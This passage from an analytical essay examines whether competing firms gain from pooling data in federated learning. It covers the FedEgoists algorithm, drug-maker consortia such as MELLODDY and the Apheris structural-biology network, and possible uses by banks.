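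The rival's data are twice as useful, but the rival's car would improve as well, which reduces firm 1's benefit. With price competition, the rival is still the better partner if γ is below about 0.73, and the foreign firm is better above that. This assumes that quality rises in proportion to the fall in error and that the rival would otherwise train alone.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) automated this choice in *Free-Rider and Conflict Aware Collaboration Formation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*. They had in mind cases like regional banks, which compete with banks in the same region but not with those elsewhere. Their algorithm, FedEgoists, starts from information about whose data would help whom and who competes with whom. It then forms groups that contain no rivals and in which every member both gives and receives help. It keeps merging groups until no permitted merger would bring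 further benefit.

Keeping rivals apart isn't enough to produce a good shared model. In one test, each of ten participants held only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and any two participants had a 5% chance of being rivals. Training alone gave an average accuracy of 80.5%. Plain federated averaging within groups of non-rivals gave 36.9%, and FedEgoists gave 81.4%, barely better than training alone. A model trained on two of the ten classes can't score 80% on all ten, so each participant's model must have been tested only on that participant's own classes. That helps explain why the shared model did so badly here and so well in the study of the incumbent and the entrant. A firm should test a shared model on the customers it expects to serve, which may include kinds of customers it doesn't yet have.

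Chen and colleagues also used intensive-care records from ten American hospitals to predict which patients would die. They scored each model by how often it ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, so guessing would score 50%. On average, the hospitals scored 58% alone, 69% with plain averaging and 75% with FedEgoists. Four of the ten hospitals did worse with plain averaging than alone, and one of them fell from 80% to 67%. With FedEgoists, only one hospital did worse than alone, but its score dropped from 68% to 57%. The scores varied a lot between runs.

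## What companies in real federated projects contributed and gained

Drug makers have run federated projects on their own confidential data, so these projects show what real rivals did. Researchers who tested the theory on Expedia bookings or standard image collections had to invent the firms. Much of the drug makers' data comes from expensive laboratory tests of how a molecule behaves, and the molecule may be one that the company hopes to sell.

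### Two projects among drug makers

In MELLODDY, ten companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK, Janssen and Novartis, trained models to predict a molecule's behaviour from its chemical structure. Hugo Ceulemans, a scientific director at Janssen, began proposing the idea to other companies around 2016, according to *Using Federated Machine Learning to Overcome the AI Scale Disadvantage* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The consortium formed in 2019 and finished its three-year pilot in 2022. The European Union paid part of the cost.

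The project's final results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), reports more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules, from more than 40,000 assays (laboratory tests). Some assays show whether a molecule acts on a particular protein, while others show how the body absorbs and breaks it down (pharmacokinetics) or whether it has unwanted effects. The companies also contributed two kinds of auxiliary data: results from screens that test each molecule at a single concentration, and images that record a molecule's biological effects.

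*Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* (2022) explains that each of the ten companies built models for its own private assays on top of a shared representation, so their final models differed. The shared representation is the part of the network that turns a molecule's structure into numbers useful for many predictions, and it was trained on all ten companies' data. A rival's records therefore helped a company only indirectly, and probably less than the same number of its own records would have.

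The second project predicts the shape that a protein and a drug molecule form together. Such models learn mostly from a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which holds more than 240,000 structures. Only about 10,600 of these contain an approved or investigational drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Apheris supplies the network's software and coordinates its nine members. Five of them (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) further trained a public model, OpenFold3, on 20,167 private structures, which roughly tripled the drug-related data behind the model.

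### How closely the members compete

All these companies sell medicines, sometimes for the same illnesses, and MELLODDY's entry on researchportal.be calls the partners' data "highly private and competitive". But they don't sell the shared model. Their chemists use it to decide which molecules to make and test next, and a new drug can take more than ten years to reach patients. Improving a rival's model hurts a company only if the rival then brings out a competing drug that it would otherwise have found later or not at all. The harm is probably much smaller than for two carmakers that put better software straight into the cars they sell.

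Companies also compete less over some predictions, such as whether a molecule is toxic, than over others. Every drug maker wants to drop toxic molecules early, whatever disease it is working on. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* describes eTRANSAFE, in which drug makers shared information from over 10,000 safety studies as "precompetitive" research.

In MELLODDY, the shared model helped most with pharmacokinetics and standard safety tests. The companies gained most on tasks where they probably had the least to lose from helping a rival. Colin-Mourre and colleagues instead expected the most useful data to come from the closest competitors. A likely reason for the difference is that drug makers run similar safety tests even when their drugs treat different illnesses.

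### Who decided how much data went in

MELLODDY's members prepared their own data and kept control of it. They treated even the similarity between two companies' molecules as a secret, so nobody could compare all the molecules across companies, according to *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*. The members therefore couldn't tell how much their data overlapped, and the headline total may overstate how much the pool added.

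According to its description, the project would use more than a billion data points on more than 10 million molecules, but the companies ended up using over twice as many of both. The theory predicts that firms will contribute as little as they can when withheld data keep their full value and no agreement binds anyone, but these ten firms don't seem to have done so.

But neither the total nor the model's accuracy would show what share of its records each company contributed. If ten companies held equal amounts of data and one withheld half of its own, the pool would shrink by 5%. On a square-root learning curve, the gain from the pool would fall by only 2.5%.

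The structure project came closer to a negotiated agreement. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes how the companies agreed on which structures to include and how good the data had to be. Each then contributed several thousand structures and used 16 processors for training. The server waited for all five companies' updates before averaging them, mainly so that each company would contribute equally to the model.

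Contributions of similar size fit the theory that firms with similar amounts of data are the most willing to pool them. But the companies' holdings may have differed more than their contributions. All the data checks ran inside each company's own systems, so partners could not see how many suitable structures a company had left out.

The network also gives each model only to the companies that take part in training it, and they own its parameters. A member therefore can't download a model without contributing, as a free rider could in the simplest version of the game, but it could still withhold its most valuable structures. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East warns that partners in a consortium may do this, and advises writing the quantity and coverage of each partner's data into a contract.

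In another arrangement, one company sets the terms. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* reports that Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models through a platform called TuneLab. Users must again contribute to get access, in this case by letting Lilly train the models on their data. They deal with Lilly and don't have to reach an agreement among themselves.

### Whether withheld data stayed useful

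Companies in these projects could still use the data they withheld, contrary to the basic model's assumption. A MELLODDY company that left an assay out of the shared training could, in principle, still combine the shared representation with its own results for that assay. The companies in the structure project own the model they trained, and nothing technical stops them from training it further on structures they withheld. Apheris sells software, called Foundry, for fine-tuning drug-discovery models on a company's internal data.

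Roche's experience with another federated system, Effiris, suggests that such fine-tuning is worthwhile. *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology* compares Effiris's shared models, which predict whether a molecule is toxic, with models Roche built in-house. The shared models covered a wider range of molecules, and fine-tuning them on Roche's data widened the range further.

The fraction of its value that a withheld record keeps for its owner, ρ, is therefore above zero, but Roche's test doesn't show how large it is.

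Drug makers contributed a great deal of data in a setting where they should have been tempted to withhold it. There are several possible reasons under the theory. Competition over the shared model may be weak, fine-tuning may recover only part of a withheld record's value, and the companies in the structure project had agreed on common rules for what to include. Because these conditions occurred together, we can't tell from the outcome which mattered most.

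### Gains over training alone

MELLODDY compared the shared model with standalone training, and all ten companies got better results with the shared model, though the gains were small. A 2026 review, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, reports each gain as a share of the gap between the score a company got alone and a perfect score. The last column of the table shows what these gains would be for typical scores.

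| Type of prediction | Company's own model | Share of the gap closed | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the molecule active? (area under the precision–recall curve) | 0.6 to 0.8 | 4% | about 0.62 to 0.81 |
| How strong is the effect? (R², the share of variation explained) | 0.3 to 0.4 | 2% | about 0.31 to 0.41 |

A perfect model would score 1 on both measures. The shared model also increased the number of molecules for which a company could make a confident prediction, by a median of 12%, compared with 5.5% in an interim test. For a chemist exploring unfamiliar molecules, this wider coverage may be more useful than a slightly better score on familiar ones.

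These figures combine results over many assays, so a company could gain overall and still do worse on some of them. *MELLODDY* also says that each company improved its "classification and/or regression models", so some companies may have gained on only one type of prediction.

Two of the findings support the theory's assumptions about learning. Adding data, including auxiliary data, kept improving the predictions but by less and less, as a learning curve with diminishing returns would imply. *Gaps in AI-Driven Pharmacokinetic Property Prediction for Early Drug Development* reports that even the companies that supplied large volumes of data benefited. This eases one worry about free riding in its second sense, that a large contributor might get nothing back from smaller partners. It doesn't settle whether joining was profitable for them, because that also depends on how much their rivals gained.

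The structure project reports much larger gains, but mostly against a different benchmark. The five companies set aside 1,056 private structures for testing. The next table shows how often each model accurately predicted the contact between protein and drug, and how often it placed the drug within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its true position. The figures for the best public model are calculated from the lead of 10 or 11 percentage points that Apheris reports elsewhere. The rest come from Apheris' *Insights into the unknown* and *Superior drug discovery models, built on federated data*.

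| Model | Accurate contact | Accurate position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before the extra training | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Average public model | 38.4% | 32.2% |
| Best public model tested | about 41% | about 36% |
| Shared model | 52.1% | 46.8% |

A drug maker deciding whether to join would also need to compare the shared model with the one it could get by fine-tuning OpenFold3 on its own structures. The companies made that comparison, and Apheris says the shared model beat every version trained on one company's data, but it doesn't give the margin in its summaries.

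The margin could be large or small, depending on how accuracy rises with more data. Suppose each company contributed a fifth of the structures, about 4,033. If accuracy on the first measure rose along a square-root curve, a company would have gained 7.4 of the 16.5 points alone, and its partners' data would have added the other 9.1. On the logarithmic curve used earlier, ln(n + 1), it would have gained 13.8 points alone and 2.7 from its partners' data. Apheris also has a commercial interest in federated learning, which is another reason to want the number.

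The companies' later decisions are better evidence that they valued the result. AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have started a second project, AISB Bind, with AstraZeneca. The other two companies, Astex and Takeda, are not among the new project's four founders. The practitioners Bi and colleagues interviewed said that most partnerships dissolved after one model, so three of five companies returning is a good rate.

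Some projects have not yet compared federated training with training alone. In April 2026, five drug makers, including Amgen, were running a pilot called FAITE to see whether federated learning helps with biologic drugs such as antibodies. Marti Head, who works on research at Amgen, says companies generate data on these drugs under different conditions and in different formats, which limits how well a model works outside the company that built it. In the theory's terms, a partner's record may be worth much less to Amgen than one of its own.

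### Banks

In their 2022 overview of cross-silo projects, Huang and colleagues mention that WeBank, a Chinese online bank, and the reinsurer Swiss Re analyse data together to provide financial and insurance services. The two sell largely different products, so they are closer to partners in separate markets than to rivals pooling data. The overview gives no figures for how much data each contributed or how the result compared with training alone.

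Detecting fraud and money laundering are natural tasks for competing banks to work on together. Few customers choose a bank for its money-laundering checks, so a bank loses little if a rival gets better at them. Fraud is a less clear case, because a rival that loses less money to it can charge customers less. Banks would have even more reason to hold back data on loans. A rival that got better at predicting who will repay could offer the safest borrowers a lower rate and leave the riskier ones to other banks.

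### Companies and data missing from the results

Only the companies that joined appear in these results, and companies that turn down such a project don't publish what they expected to lose. In *Paper comment* (2023), someone who took part in the earliest talks about MELLODDY calls its start a "painful process". The theory predicts that firms with the most data and the closest competitors will often stay out, and that those who join will expect to gain. The fact that all ten members gained therefore doesn't show whether pooling suits nearly every drug maker or only those ten. The European funding makes this harder to judge, because some members might not have joined at their own expense.

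Withheld data are almost as hard to observe. A company that kept back its most promising molecules would have little reason to say so, since a rival might learn something about its plans even from the number withheld. An outside auditor could compare what each company held with what it contributed and publish only a total for the whole group. That would show whether members contributed nearly everything or just a large amount, which readers can't tell from the totals already published.

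Partners can also choose a task on which they hardly compete. Almost any version of the theory then predicts that they will contribute all their data, even with perfect fine-tuning, because helping a rival does them no harm. A project on the molecules that companies are racing to develop would be a harder test. AISB Bind is closer to such a project. Its four founders are pooling structures, screening results and measurements of how tightly molecules bind to their targets, and they intend to use the model to find and improve promising molecules.
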